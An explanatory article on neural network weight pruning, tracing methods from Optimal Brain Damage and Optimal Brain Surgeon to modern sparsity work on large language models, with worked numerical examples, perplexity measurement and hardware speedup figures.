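# Pruning neural network weights, from Optimal Brain Damage to SparseGPT and Wanda

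## What is weight pruning, and how is the damage measured?

Weight pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Each weight is an adjustable number that sets the strength of one connection from an input to an output, and training adjusts the weights until the network does well on its training examples. To prune a network, researchers remove weights that seem to matter little, then measure how much worse the network performs. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) reported that a reasonable network could lose half or more of its weights and work just as well, or better. Researchers have since pruned networks of up to 176 billion weights, using methods that differ mainly in how they choose which weights to remove.

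### One layer with a weight missing

Most of a network's weights sit in layers that only multiply and add. Such a layer takes a list of input numbers $x$ and turns it into a list of outputs $y$ by means of a table of weights $W$, in short $y = Wx$. Each row of the table belongs to one output. Here is a layer with four inputs and two outputs:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & -0.5 & 0.1 & 1.0 \\ 0.3 & 3.0 & -0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}
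\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 2.3 \\ 6.1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The first output is 2.0×1 − 0.5×2 + 0.1×3 + 1.0×1 = 2.3. Set the 0.1 to zero and it drops to 2.0, while the second output stays where it was. The change of 0.3 is the weight multiplied by its input, so the size of the weight is only half the story. Had the third input been 30, removing the same small weight would have cost 3.0. (Large language models do have a few input channels far larger than the rest, known as outlier features.)

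Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. In this example it removes four of the eight weights, a sparsity of 50%; at 90% sparsity, one weight in ten would remain. The mask records which weights stay. It is a table of the same shape as the weights, with a one for each kept weight and a zero for each removed one, and here its rows are 1 1 0 1 and 0 1 0 0. The original network with all its weights, usually called the dense model, had outputs of 2.3 and 6.1, and the pruned network's are 2.0 and 6.0. The second output lost three of its four weights but changed by only 0.1. The three missing contributions (0.3, −0.6 and 0.4) nearly cancelled, so the damage from removing the weights together is not the sum of the damages from removing each one alone.

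One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights in a single pass, with no further training. The older practice is retraining, which continues gradient training on the surviving weights. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained a network, cut every connection below a threshold, retrained what remained, and repeated the cycle. Some one-shot methods also make a weight update, a computed correction to the surviving weights. In the example, raising the 2.0 to 2.3 repairs the first output exactly for this input, but it would not for most other inputs. A correction that works in general has to be based on typical inputs. These come from calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model to record what each layer receives. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, used 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens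 long, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

### Single weights, two in four, and whole neurons

The mask above is unstructured, meaning that the zeros can be anywhere. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, calls this the most commonly studied kind of sparsity. A stricter pattern, 2:4 sparsity, requires two zeros in every group of four neighbouring weights. The example doesn't fit this pattern because its first row has one zero and its second has three. To fit it, the −0.5 in the first row must be set to zero and the 0.4 in the second can be restored, which makes the outputs 3.0 and 6.4. The sum of the squared changes rises from 0.10 to 0.58 at the same sparsity.

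Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers, which in the example would mean deleting an entire row or column. This leaves a smaller table with no holes in it, which is why structured pruning suits standard hardware, according to *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025). However, structured pruning can't remove as much of a network without losing accuracy. Frantar and Alistarh note that good methods easily remove 90% of the single weights in ResNet50, an image classifier, but that removing more than half of it in whole columns without losing accuracy is hard even with long retraining. The methods in the following sections remove single weights, occasionally with 2:4 sparsity as an extra constraint.

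A zero takes up as much memory as any other number, and an ordinary multiplication routine still multiplies by it, so removing single weights does not by itself make a model smaller or faster. Macko and Boža (2025) measured this in *MACKO* on Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights. In ordinary dense storage, the model took 13.59 GB and produced about 66.5 tokens a second on a consumer graphics card, whether 20% or 90% of its weights were zero. In their format, which skips the zeros, the model took 8.87 GB and ran at 98.6 tokens a second with half its weights zero (50% sparsity). At 20% sparsity it took 13.77 GB, slightly more than in dense storage.

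The extra space stores the positions of the surviving weights. If each surviving 16-bit weight needs a 16-bit column number, it takes twice the space, so removing half the weights saves nothing. Macko and Boža instead store the distance from each remaining weight to the next, in 4 bits. Han and colleagues had used the same method with 5 bits in their largest layers and kept the overhead to 15.6%.

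Speedups are harder to get on data-centre chips because their dense routines are very fast. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* that every earlier sparse routine was slower than the dense one at around 50% sparsity. Their routine is faster than the dense one when a model generates text token by token, but still slower when the model reads a long prompt.

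The 2:4 pattern is designed to avoid this problem. There are only six ways to keep two weights out of four, so their positions fit in a few bits, and some chips have circuits that skip the zeros. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports nearly a twofold speedup for large matrix multiplications on such circuits. Whole models gain less. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, found that small 2:4 multiplications can run slower than dense ones, and got at most a 1.2-fold speedup in text generation from a hybrid that leaves part of each pruned table dense. Software support has also declined. According to vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?*, the documentation of a widely used compression tool, the tool has dropped sparse formats, including 2:4, "due to lack of hardware support and user interest". NVIDIA describes its Rubin chip as applying the 2:4 pattern to attention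 scores, which a model computes afresh for each text, rather than to stored weights. A sparsity figure therefore measures how many weights are zero, not how much memory or time pruning saves.

### Error, slope and curvature

To prune well, we need to estimate the damage from removing each weight. The usual starting point is an error function $E$, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are over a set of examples, for example by averaging the squared difference between its answers and the right ones. $E$ depends on all the weights, and the saliency of a weight is the increase in $E$ when that weight is set to zero. We could measure saliency directly by zeroing each weight in turn and rerunning all the examples, but a network with a million weights would need a million such runs.

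Calculus offers a shortcut. The gradient of $E$ is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving the rate at which the error changes when that weight moves a little. Training follows these slopes downhill until they are close to zero. That makes the gradient nearly useless for choosing what to prune, since at the end of training almost every weight looks equally harmless to nudge. The weights still differ in how quickly the error climbs once they move further, and that is curvature. For one weight, with all the others held still, the bottom of the valley looks like a parabola:

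$$
E(w) = E_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(w - w^*)^2
$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained value, $E_0$ is the error at that value, and $h$ is the second derivative, or curvature, which is large for a narrow valley and small for a wide one. Pruning sets the weight to zero, which raises the error by $\tfrac{1}{2} h (w^*)^2$. Removing a weight of 2.0 in a wide valley with curvature 0.1 raises the error by 0.2, while removing a weight of 0.5 in a narrow valley with curvature 4 raises it by 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight first because it is smaller, even though this raises the error more.

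The same formula applies to the small layer above if the error is the squared change in its output. Removing a weight $w$ with input $x$ changes the output by $wx$, so the error is $w^2x^2$ and the curvature is $2x^2$. For the weight 0.1 with input 3, the curvature is 18 and the formula gives $\frac{1}{2} \times 18 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09$, which is the square of the 0.3 change in the output. The curvature in a layer like this depends only on the inputs, so a sample of calibration text is enough to estimate it.

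With more than one weight, the curvature becomes a table called the Hessian, which holds a second derivative for every pair of weights. Its diagonal contains the $h$ of each weight. The other entries give the change in one weight's slope when a different weight moves, and they capture the kind of cancelling that spared the second output in the example. A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. The parabola is also only an approximation for a whole network, and it tends to be less accurate for large weights because they have to move further to reach zero.

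### Perplexity

For an image classifier the damage is easy to state as a rise in the percentage of wrong answers. Language models have no single right answer at each step, and the standard measure for them is perplexity. The model reads a test text and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. One takes the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came, averages their logarithms, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* sets out:

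$$
\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_i\right)
$$

Suppose the text is four tokens long and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given every token a probability of 1/4. Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 1. If the model had given the last token a probability of only 1/1024, the perplexity would be 16, so one badly predicted token can raise the score a lot. Frantar and Alistarh measured a perplexity of 8.35 for the dense OPT-175B, an open language model with 175 billion weights, and about 43,000 after magnitude pruning had removed half of the weights. The model's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, and giving them all equal probability would score about 50,000, so the pruned model did little better than random guessing.

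Perplexities are comparable only within one paper, because they depend on the test text, how it is split into tokens, and how much preceding text the model can see. Hugging Face ran the same GPT-2 model on the same text twice and got 19.44 when the text was split into separate blocks, but 16.44 when the blocks overlapped, which gave each prediction more preceding text. *RSQ* (2025), a paper on quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits), notes that some groups test the Llama models with 4,096 tokens of context and others with 2,048, and that longer contexts generally lower the score.

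The dense Llama 2 7B, with nothing removed, has a perplexity of 5.12 in *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) and 5.47 in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (2025). That gap of 0.35 is more than a third of the increase that *The Sparsity Whisperer* reports when SparseGPT prunes half the weights, from 5.12 to 6.09. Labels can also mislead. Lu and colleagues list 5.47 for "Llama 7B", but the quantisation benchmark gives that figure for Llama 2 and 5.68 for the original Llama. The sound comparison is between a pruned model and its own dense baseline under identical settings. *RSQ* found that the gaps between methods stayed fairly steady as the context length changed.

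Researchers also report accuracy on tasks such as answering questions or completing a passage. These scores are easier to interpret than perplexity but noisier. In Frantar and Alistarh's experiments, OPT-175B scored 75.59% on one passage-completion test before pruning and 80.92% after pruning to the 2:4 pattern, even though pruning made its perplexity worse.

### Why people prune

The reasons for pruning have changed over the decades, and so has what counts as a good result. Around 1990 the main problem was too little data. Le Cun and colleagues had about 9,300 training examples for their digit recogniser, and they expected a network with too many weights for its data to do badly on new digits. They hoped pruning would make the network better as well as faster. By 2015 the concern was running networks on mobile devices. Han and colleagues cited figures of 640 picojoules to fetch a number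 from main memory and 0.9 to add two numbers. They calculated that a network with a billion connections, running 20 times a second, would use 12.8 watts on memory access alone. Today the main reason to prune is that language models are expensive to run. Frantar and Alistarh calculated that a model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 GB in 16-bit form and needs five 80 GB graphics chips to hold it. People who prune a model of that size mostly hope to lose as little performance as possible.

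Frantar and Alistarh removed around 100 billion weights from models of this size with only a small loss, although training had set those weights at considerable expense. Their result raises the question of what most of a network's weights contribute.

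## How does Optimal Brain Damage choose which weights to delete?

Optimal Brain Damage ranks weights by their saliency, which it estimates from the curvature of the error. Earlier methods relied on the size of the weights or the slope of the error.

### Pruning before 1989

Pruning is almost as old as multilayer networks. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), an overview of the field's history, describes how the Soviet researcher Ivakhnenko and his colleagues, starting in 1965, grew networks layer by layer and then removed unneeded units using a separate set of examples.

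In the late 1980s several groups used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Weights that the training examples keep pushing away from zero survive, and the rest drift towards it. The simplest version adds a penalty of $w^2$ to the error. Hanson and Pratt explain in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* that this has the disadvantage of making large weights decay at the same proportional rate as small ones. David Rumelhart had suggested the penalty $w^2/(1+w^2)$ instead, which levels off for large weights. Its slope is $2w/(1+w^2)^2$, so the pull towards zero is 0.64 on a weight of 0.5 but only 0.06 on a weight of 3, compared with 1 and 6 under the $w^2$ penalty. Hanson and Pratt tried two similar penalties on whole hidden units and ended up with fewer units, but as many as 75% of their runs on one type of problem failed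 to converge in the time allowed. Le Cun and colleagues also complained that such penalties slowed learning and needed careful tuning to avoid catastrophic effects.

In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky trained the network first and then removed whole units. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To estimate this without removing each unit in turn and rerunning the examples, they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, where 1 leaves the unit unchanged and 0 removes it. They then calculated how fast the error changes as the coefficient starts to fall from 1. This rate equals the unit's relevance if the error keeps changing at the same rate until the coefficient reaches 0.

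Mozer and Smolensky applied this method to a network with two hidden units, one handling a general rule that covered 15 of 16 cases and the other handling the single exception. Because training had left the slopes of the squared error near zero, the method ranked the units in the wrong order, scoring the rule unit 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. When they measured relevance with the absolute error instead, whose slope does not shrink as the outputs approach their targets, the scores became 1.49 and 0.17. They also mention that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for single connections. The version that Le Cun, Denker and Solla published keeps the squared error and uses its second derivative.

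### From the Taylor series to a score

A Taylor series predicts the value of a function near a known point from its derivatives at that point. If each weight $w_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta w_i$, the error changes by

$$
\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j + O(\|\delta w\|^3)
$$

The $g_i$ are the slopes, the $h_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of the Hessian, and the $h_{ij}$ are its cross terms, one for each pair of weights. The last term covers the third and higher derivatives. Using this formula directly to find the set of weights whose deletion raises $E$ least is practically impossible, so Le Cun and colleagues made three simplifying assumptions.

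*Optimal Brain Damage* assumes that training has reached a minimum, so every slope is zero and the first sum vanishes. At a minimum, no $h_{ii}$ can be negative either, so the simplified formula never predicts that a deletion will reduce the training error. In practice, people often stop training before the slopes reach zero. In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) consider this a minor problem because the slope term is easy to put back.

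Optimal Brain Damage also assumes that the error is quadratic, following a parabola all the way from the weight's trained value to zero, which removes the higher-order terms. Reed and Marks have a stronger objection to this assumption. A Taylor series is reliable for small changes, and deleting a weight may not be a small change.

The cross terms were the main computational obstacle. The digit recogniser in the paper had about 2,600 adjustable parameters, so its Hessian had roughly 6.5 million entries. Le Cun and colleagues ignored all the entries off the diagonal, although real Hessians are rarely diagonal. This amounts to assuming that deleting several weights costs exactly as much as the separate deletions added together. Only one sum is left:

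$$
\delta E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2
$$

Deleting weight $k$ changes it by $-w_k$, which gives the same saliency as the parabola for a single weight:

$$
s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2
$$

If every weight had the same curvature, the formula would rank the weights in the same order as magnitude pruning. Researchers were still using the formula to prune language models in 2026.

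### Passing the curvature backwards

The formula is useful only if the curvatures can be computed quickly. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues report in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a companion paper on the same digit recogniser, that 30 passes through the training data took about three days on their workstation, or more than two hours a pass. Testing the deletion of each parameter directly would have taken about 2,600 passes. Even if a pass without training took a third as long, the tests would have taken nearly three months.

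Back-propagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the network's outputs and works back one layer at a time. Curvature can travel the same way. Let $a_i$ be the weighted sum of inputs arriving at unit $i$, and let $x_i = f(a_i)$ be the unit's output, where $f$ is an S-shaped squashing function. The weight $w_{ij}$ multiplies the output of unit $j$ on its way to unit $i$, so changing the weight changes $a_i$ by $x_j$ times as much. Therefore

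$$
\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial w_{ij}^2} = \frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a_i^2}\,x_j^2
$$

This leaves one curvature to find for each unit. At an output unit with target $d_i$, differentiating the squared error twice gives $2f'(a_i)^2 - 2(d_i - x_i)f''(a_i)$. For a unit further back, the curvature comes from the units $k$ in the next layer. Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as

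$$
\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a_i^2} \approx f'(a_i)^2 \sum_k w_{ki}^2\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial a_k^2} + f''(a_i)\sum_k w_{ki}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_k}
$$

The second sum contains only ordinary slopes, which back-propagation computes anyway. Leaving out the terms with $f''$ is a further shortcut, and it ensures that no computed curvature is negative.

Suppose a unit's $f$ is a straight line with slope 1, so $f''$ is zero. If the unit sends its output through weights of 2 and 0.5 to two units with curvatures of 1 and 4, its own curvature is 2²×1 + 0.5²×4 = 5. A weight of 0.2 that connects an input of 3 to this unit then has a curvature of 5×3² = 45 and a saliency of ½×45×0.2² = 0.9. The small weight scores highly because its input is large and the error is sensitive to the unit it leads to. One backward sweep per training example, averaged over the examples, gives the curvature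 of every weight and takes about as much computation as the gradient.

The rule for earlier layers only approximates the diagonal. The exact version sums over every pair of units in the next layer, which takes far more computation in wide layers. The approximate rule pairs each unit only with itself. Optimal Brain Damage therefore ignores cross terms between weights when it adds up saliencies, and cross terms between units when it computes each saliency. Elsayed and colleagues checked how much the second omission matters in a small network trained on handwritten characters. They compared the size of the diagonal with the size of the whole table of unit curvatures, on a scale where 1 means there are no cross terms. After training, the four hidden layers scored between 0.54 and 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a random table. Elsayed and colleagues still describe the accuracy of the 1989 rule as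 poor, and they greatly improved it by using exact curvatures at the output layer. This weakness does not affect the digit recogniser, because each of its output units has its own squared error, for which the output formula above is exact.

### The recipe and the digit experiments

Le Cun and colleagues give the procedure in six steps:

1. Choose a reasonable network architecture.
2. Train the network until it reaches a reasonable solution.
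3. Compute the curvature of each parameter.
4. Compute each saliency, $hw^2/2$.
5. Sort the parameters by saliency and delete some of the lowest.
6. Go back to step 2.

Deleted parameters stay at zero during later training, though the paper mentions variants that shrink parameters instead of deleting them, or that let deleted parameters become nonzero again. The procedure doesn't specify how many parameters to delete in each round or when to stop.

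The test network read digits from American postal codes, scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, because it applied the same few weights at many positions in the image. In its first layer, each group of 576 units shared one set of 26 weights, so one deletion could remove hundreds of connections. To get the curvature of a shared parameter, Le Cun and colleagues added up the curvatures of all its connections.

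Optimal Brain Damage reports approximately 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples. These numbers may be a slip, because they match the counts of handwritten and printed digits in the whole collection, which the companion paper gives as 9,298 and 3,349. In that paper, Le Cun and colleagues trained on a mixture of 9,840 handwritten and printed digits and tested on 2,707 others.

In the experiments, deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. Reed and Marks found a likely reason for saliency's advantage when they deleted weights one at a time from a tiny network with three hidden units. Deleting smaller weights usually did less damage, but the results fell along two separate lines, roughly one for each layer of weights. Weights of the same magnitude therefore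 did different amounts of damage depending on their layer, and curvature can correct for that.

Le Cun and colleagues then compared the measured error with the sum of the deleted parameters' saliencies. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or roughly 30% of the parameters, after which the measured error rose faster than predicted. With retraining, the network could lose up to about 1,500 parameters, nearly 60% of the total, while its squared error stayed almost the same on both training and test examples. About 1,100 parameters were therefore enough for the task, although the other 1,500 may well have contributed before retraining adjusted the rest. The paper shows no retrained curve for magnitude pruning, so it is unclear how much of saliency's advantage would have remained after retraining. All of these results come from one network on one task.

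### Cutting out a whole layer

Optimal Brain Damage had also helped produce the 2,578-parameter network. Le Cun and colleagues charted the saliencies of its predecessor's roughly 10,000 parameters to see where the network could be smaller, and were surprised to find that several large groups of parameters were expendable. They removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters.

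The squared error rose tenfold on the training examples but only 50% on the test examples, and the network misclassified a smaller percentage of the test digits. Classification can improve while squared error rises because it depends only on which output is highest. The network had ten output units, one for each digit, with a target of +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. An output of 0.6 for the right digit adds to the squared error, but the answer is still right if the other nine outputs are lower. Le Cun and colleagues concluded that squared error was not the best objective for this task. The much larger rise on the training examples also suggests that much of what the layer did was fit those particular examples more closely.

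Together with other design changes, this work cut the network's parameters by a factor of four, and automatic deletion then cut them by a further factor of more than two. Speed improved significantly and accuracy slightly. Le Cun and colleagues stressed that they had started from a state-of-the-art network, since a foolish one would be easy to improve greatly. People decided how to make the first reduction, using the saliency charts as a guide, so only the second can be credited to the automatic method.

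Le Cun and colleagues connected these results to minimum description length, a principle that measures a model's complexity by the number of bits needed to describe it. In their view, a network with a short description is more likely to handle new examples correctly, because it has presumably extracted the essence of the data and left out the redundancy. The number of non-zero parameters is a crude version of this measure, and in a separate paper they used second derivatives to build a better one. Rounding a weight by $\delta$ raises the error by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, so a weight with low curvature $h$ needs fewer digits. If its saliency is below the acceptable error, the weight can be rounded to zero, which is the same as pruning it.

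Mozer and Smolensky had been surprised by a similar result. In their simulations, removing a hidden unit often left performance above the required level even without further training. They took this as a sign that the network was not spreading its solution across all the units, whereas the conventional wisdom was that a network with spare hidden units would use them all to memorise its training examples.

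### Why the prediction fails after 800 deletions

Le Cun and colleagues attribute the growing error to the terms they dropped from the Taylor series. Higher-order terms matter more as pruning reaches the larger weights, because setting a larger weight to zero is a bigger change, and the squashing functions curve more over it.

Deleting a few weights at a time and recomputing the saliencies, as the six-step recipe does, may not fully solve this problem. When Reed and Marks tested individual scores in their tiny network, low saliencies predicted the damage from deletion reasonably well at first. The predictions were worse after they had pruned part of the network, even when they retrained it and recalculated the scores. Deleting some low-saliency weights then did much more damage than deleting weights with higher saliencies.

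The cross terms become more important as more weights are deleted, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of weights. Eight hundred deleted parameters form about 320,000 pairs, and 1,500 form more than 1.1 million. Suppose two weights of 1.0 feed the same output and both always receive an input of 1. Deleting either one changes the output by 1, so if the error is the squared change, each has a saliency of 1. Adding the saliencies predicts an error of 2 for deleting both, but the output changes by 2, so the actual error is 4. If the weights were 1.0 and −1.0, the predicted error would still be 2, but the actual error would be zero.

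## What does Optimal Brain Surgeon gain by adjusting the weights that remain?

Optimal Brain Damage deletes weights without adjusting the others, and relies on retraining to reduce the resulting error. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) introduced a method that calculates how to adjust the other weights when it deletes one, which is why they called it Optimal Brain Surgeon. The method keeps the cross terms of the Hessian, which Le Cun and colleagues had dropped. Hassibi and Stork were surprised to find that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they studied, with many cross terms about as large as the diagonal entries.

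### Deriving the correction

The method assumes, as Optimal Brain Damage does, that training has reached a minimum and that the error is quadratic around it. If $\delta w$ is the list of changes to all the weights and $H$ is the Hessian, the error rises by

$$
\delta E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^{T} H\,\delta w
$$

This is shorthand for half the sum of $h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j$ over every pair of weights. Deleting weight $q$ fixes one of the changes, because $\delta w_q + w_q$ must equal zero. The other weights can still change, and Optimal Brain Surgeon finds the changes that raise the error least.

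A Lagrange multiplier handles the constraint. One multiplies the constraint by an unknown number $\lambda$ and adds it to the quantity being minimised:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^{T} H\,\delta w + \lambda\,(\delta w_q + w_q)
$$

At the best solution, the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to every change is zero, so $H\,\delta w + \lambda e_q = 0$, where $e_q$ is a list with a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives $\delta w = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$, and $H^{-1}e_q$ is simply column $q$ of the inverse. Entry $q$ of this solution has to be $-w_q$, which means that $\lambda = w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. Substituting this value yields both the correction and its cost:

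$$
\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q
\qquad\qquad
L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}
$$

$L_q$ is the saliency of weight $q$, now defined as the rise in error after the other weights have been adjusted. The procedure computes $H^{-1}$, finds the weight with the smallest $L_q$, deletes it and applies $\delta w$ to the rest. It then recomputes $H^{-1}$ and repeats, stopping when even the deletion with the smallest $L_q$ would raise the error too much.

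If all the cross terms are zero, $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ equals the curvature $h_{qq}$, so the saliency reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage formula and the corrections to the other weights vanish. With cross terms, $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ can be much smaller than $h_{qq}$, because it measures how steeply the error rises as weight $q$ changes and the other weights are adjusted to minimize the increase.

### Three weights

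Take a network with three weights, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and this Hessian:

$$
H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
H^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 & -4.74 & 0 \\ -4.74 & 5.26 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The 0.9 links the first two weights. In a layer that only multiplies and adds, such an entry appears when two inputs tend to rise and fall together. The two methods score the weights as follows:

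| Weight | Value | Cost with the others fixed (Optimal Brain Damage) | Cost after adjustment (Optimal Brain Surgeon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| Second | 1.1 | 0.605 | 0.115 |
| Third | 1.2 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight because it is the smallest, and pays 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage deletes the third, which lies in a wide valley, and pays 0.144. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the first weight, like magnitude pruning, but its correction is

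$$
\delta w = -\frac{1.0}{5.26}\begin{pmatrix} 5.26 \\ -4.74 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.0 \\ 0.9 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The second weight therefore moves from 1.1 to 2.0, and the third does not change. The estimated loss rises by ½ × (1 + 0.81 − 1.62) = 0.095. The cross term contributes the −1.62, and without it the adjustment would have made the increase larger.

A weight that matters a good deal in the original network can thus be removable if another weight can compensate for it. Deleting the first weight without adjusting the second would have increased the error by 0.5. Adjusting the second keeps the increase small only because it receives nearly the same input as the first.

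At the start, deleting the second weight would also have increased the error only slightly, by 0.115. Once the first weight has been deleted and the second adjusted to compensate, deleting the second increases the error by 2.0, so the procedure has to recompute the saliencies after every deletion.

In this example, retraining with the first weight held at zero would also move the second weight to 2.0, because the error is lowest there. If each method deleted two weights and retrained fully after each deletion, all three would finish with only the second weight left, at 2.0. Computing the correction saves the training time and lets Optimal Brain Surgeon compare candidate weights by how much deleting each one would raise the error after the correction. Experiments on real networks are needed to show whether the better choice of weights still matters after retraining.

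### XOR: when retraining cannot repair the choice

Hassibi and Stork first tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on XOR, a standard small problem in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their network had two hidden units and nine weights, and training had brought its error to zero. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Magnitude pruning removed one leading into the output unit, while the other two methods removed weights leading into the same hidden unit.

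After Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a weight and adjusted the rest, the network still solved XOR perfectly without retraining. Gradient descent could not bring the error back to zero in the networks pruned by magnitude or by Optimal Brain Damage. When Hassibi and Stork trained the network again from other starting values, those two methods sometimes deleted a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. They called it "wishful thinking" to believe that further training can correct many wrong deletions.

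XOR is a severe test, however, because a network with nine weights can lose few of them. A larger network may have many weights that are acceptable to remove at each step, and a poor choice early on may do less harm.

### The MONK's problems

*The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) compared more than a dozen learning programs on three artificial tasks. Each task describes robots by six attributes, such as head shape, jacket colour and whether the robot is smiling, which allow 432 different robots. A hidden rule divides the robots into two classes, and a program must learn it from 122 to 169 examples, depending on the task. In the third task, about 5% of the training labels are wrong.

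Neural networks trained with weight decay did very well in that comparison. Hassibi and Stork compared them with networks pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon, without retraining:

| Rule | Weights before | Weights after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| Exactly two of the six attributes have their first listed value | 39 | 15 | 100% |
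| The jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

Weight decay had already partly protected the unpruned networks against excess weights. Accuracy on the training examples did not change either. A follow-up paper gives 16 weights instead of 15 for the second problem.

The four weights left on the third problem may not encode the whole rule. The part about green jackets and swords covers only 12 robots that the rest of the rule misses. A network that encoded only the rest would classify 420 of the 432 robots correctly, or 97.2%. The unpruned network had the same score, so pruning may have lost nothing.

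Hassibi and Stork hoped that such small networks would also be easier to understand. They wrote that the pruned network for the first problem was simple enough for existing rule-extraction methods to recover the logical rule behind the data. Optimal Brain Surgeon might therefore help answer the common criticism that neural networks are unintelligible. The paper includes a drawing of the 14-weight network but no rule extracted from it, and in this case the rule was already known.

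### NETtalk

A much larger test used NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) introduced in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. It reads English spelling through a seven-letter window and produces the speech sound for the middle letter. It had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. Its performance declined slowly when Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged its weights at random, and they concluded that "no single link or processing unit is essential".

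Hassibi and Stork trained a smaller version of NETtalk with 5,546 weights, which had a test error of 5,259. They pruned it to 2,438 weights, retrained it, and pruned it again to 1,560. This removed 72% of the weights, and the test error fell by about 11%, to 4,701. In their abstract, they compare the 1,560 weights with the 18,000 in the original NETtalk, but most of that difference comes from starting with a smaller network. They also didn't report what magnitude pruning or Optimal Brain Damage would have achieved on the same network, so the result doesn't show how much adjusting the remaining weights contributed.

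The three-weight example suggests one way to read Sejnowski and Rosenberg's observation. Either of the first two weights could replace the other, so neither was essential, but removing both did harm. A network can therefore keep working without any one connection and still depend on most of them together. NETtalk could also work without a large share of its connections at once, provided that the rest could adjust.

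### The correction against retraining

In a follow-up paper, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compared the method directly with retrained Optimal Brain Damage. They trained a network with 64 weights to classify generated points from two overlapping categories. They retrained the network for 60 rounds after every Optimal Brain Damage deletion but did no retraining with Optimal Brain Surgeon.

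Optimal Brain Damage had slightly lower training error at first, because the original network had not quite reached its minimum error and retraining could still improve it. Optimal Brain Surgeon then had lower training error until it had removed about 24 weights. The contrast was sharper in test error, which fell steadily with Optimal Brain Surgeon until 22 weights were gone, but moved erratically and generally rose with Optimal Brain Damage.

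Hassibi and colleagues blame the retraining, arguing that gradient training pulls the network back towards the accidental details of its training examples, which pruning had started to remove. Optimal Brain Surgeon's correction instead tries to keep the network's outputs where they were. The researchers got a similar result with a network that controlled the voltage in a photocopier. Its error was 0.0124 with all 65 weights. After pruning to 34 weights, the error was 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 with retrained Optimal Brain Damage.

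These comparisons come from the method's inventors and involve networks with fewer than 70 weights. The results also depend on how one retrains, since stopping earlier or using more data would reduce the overfitting that Hassibi and colleagues describe.

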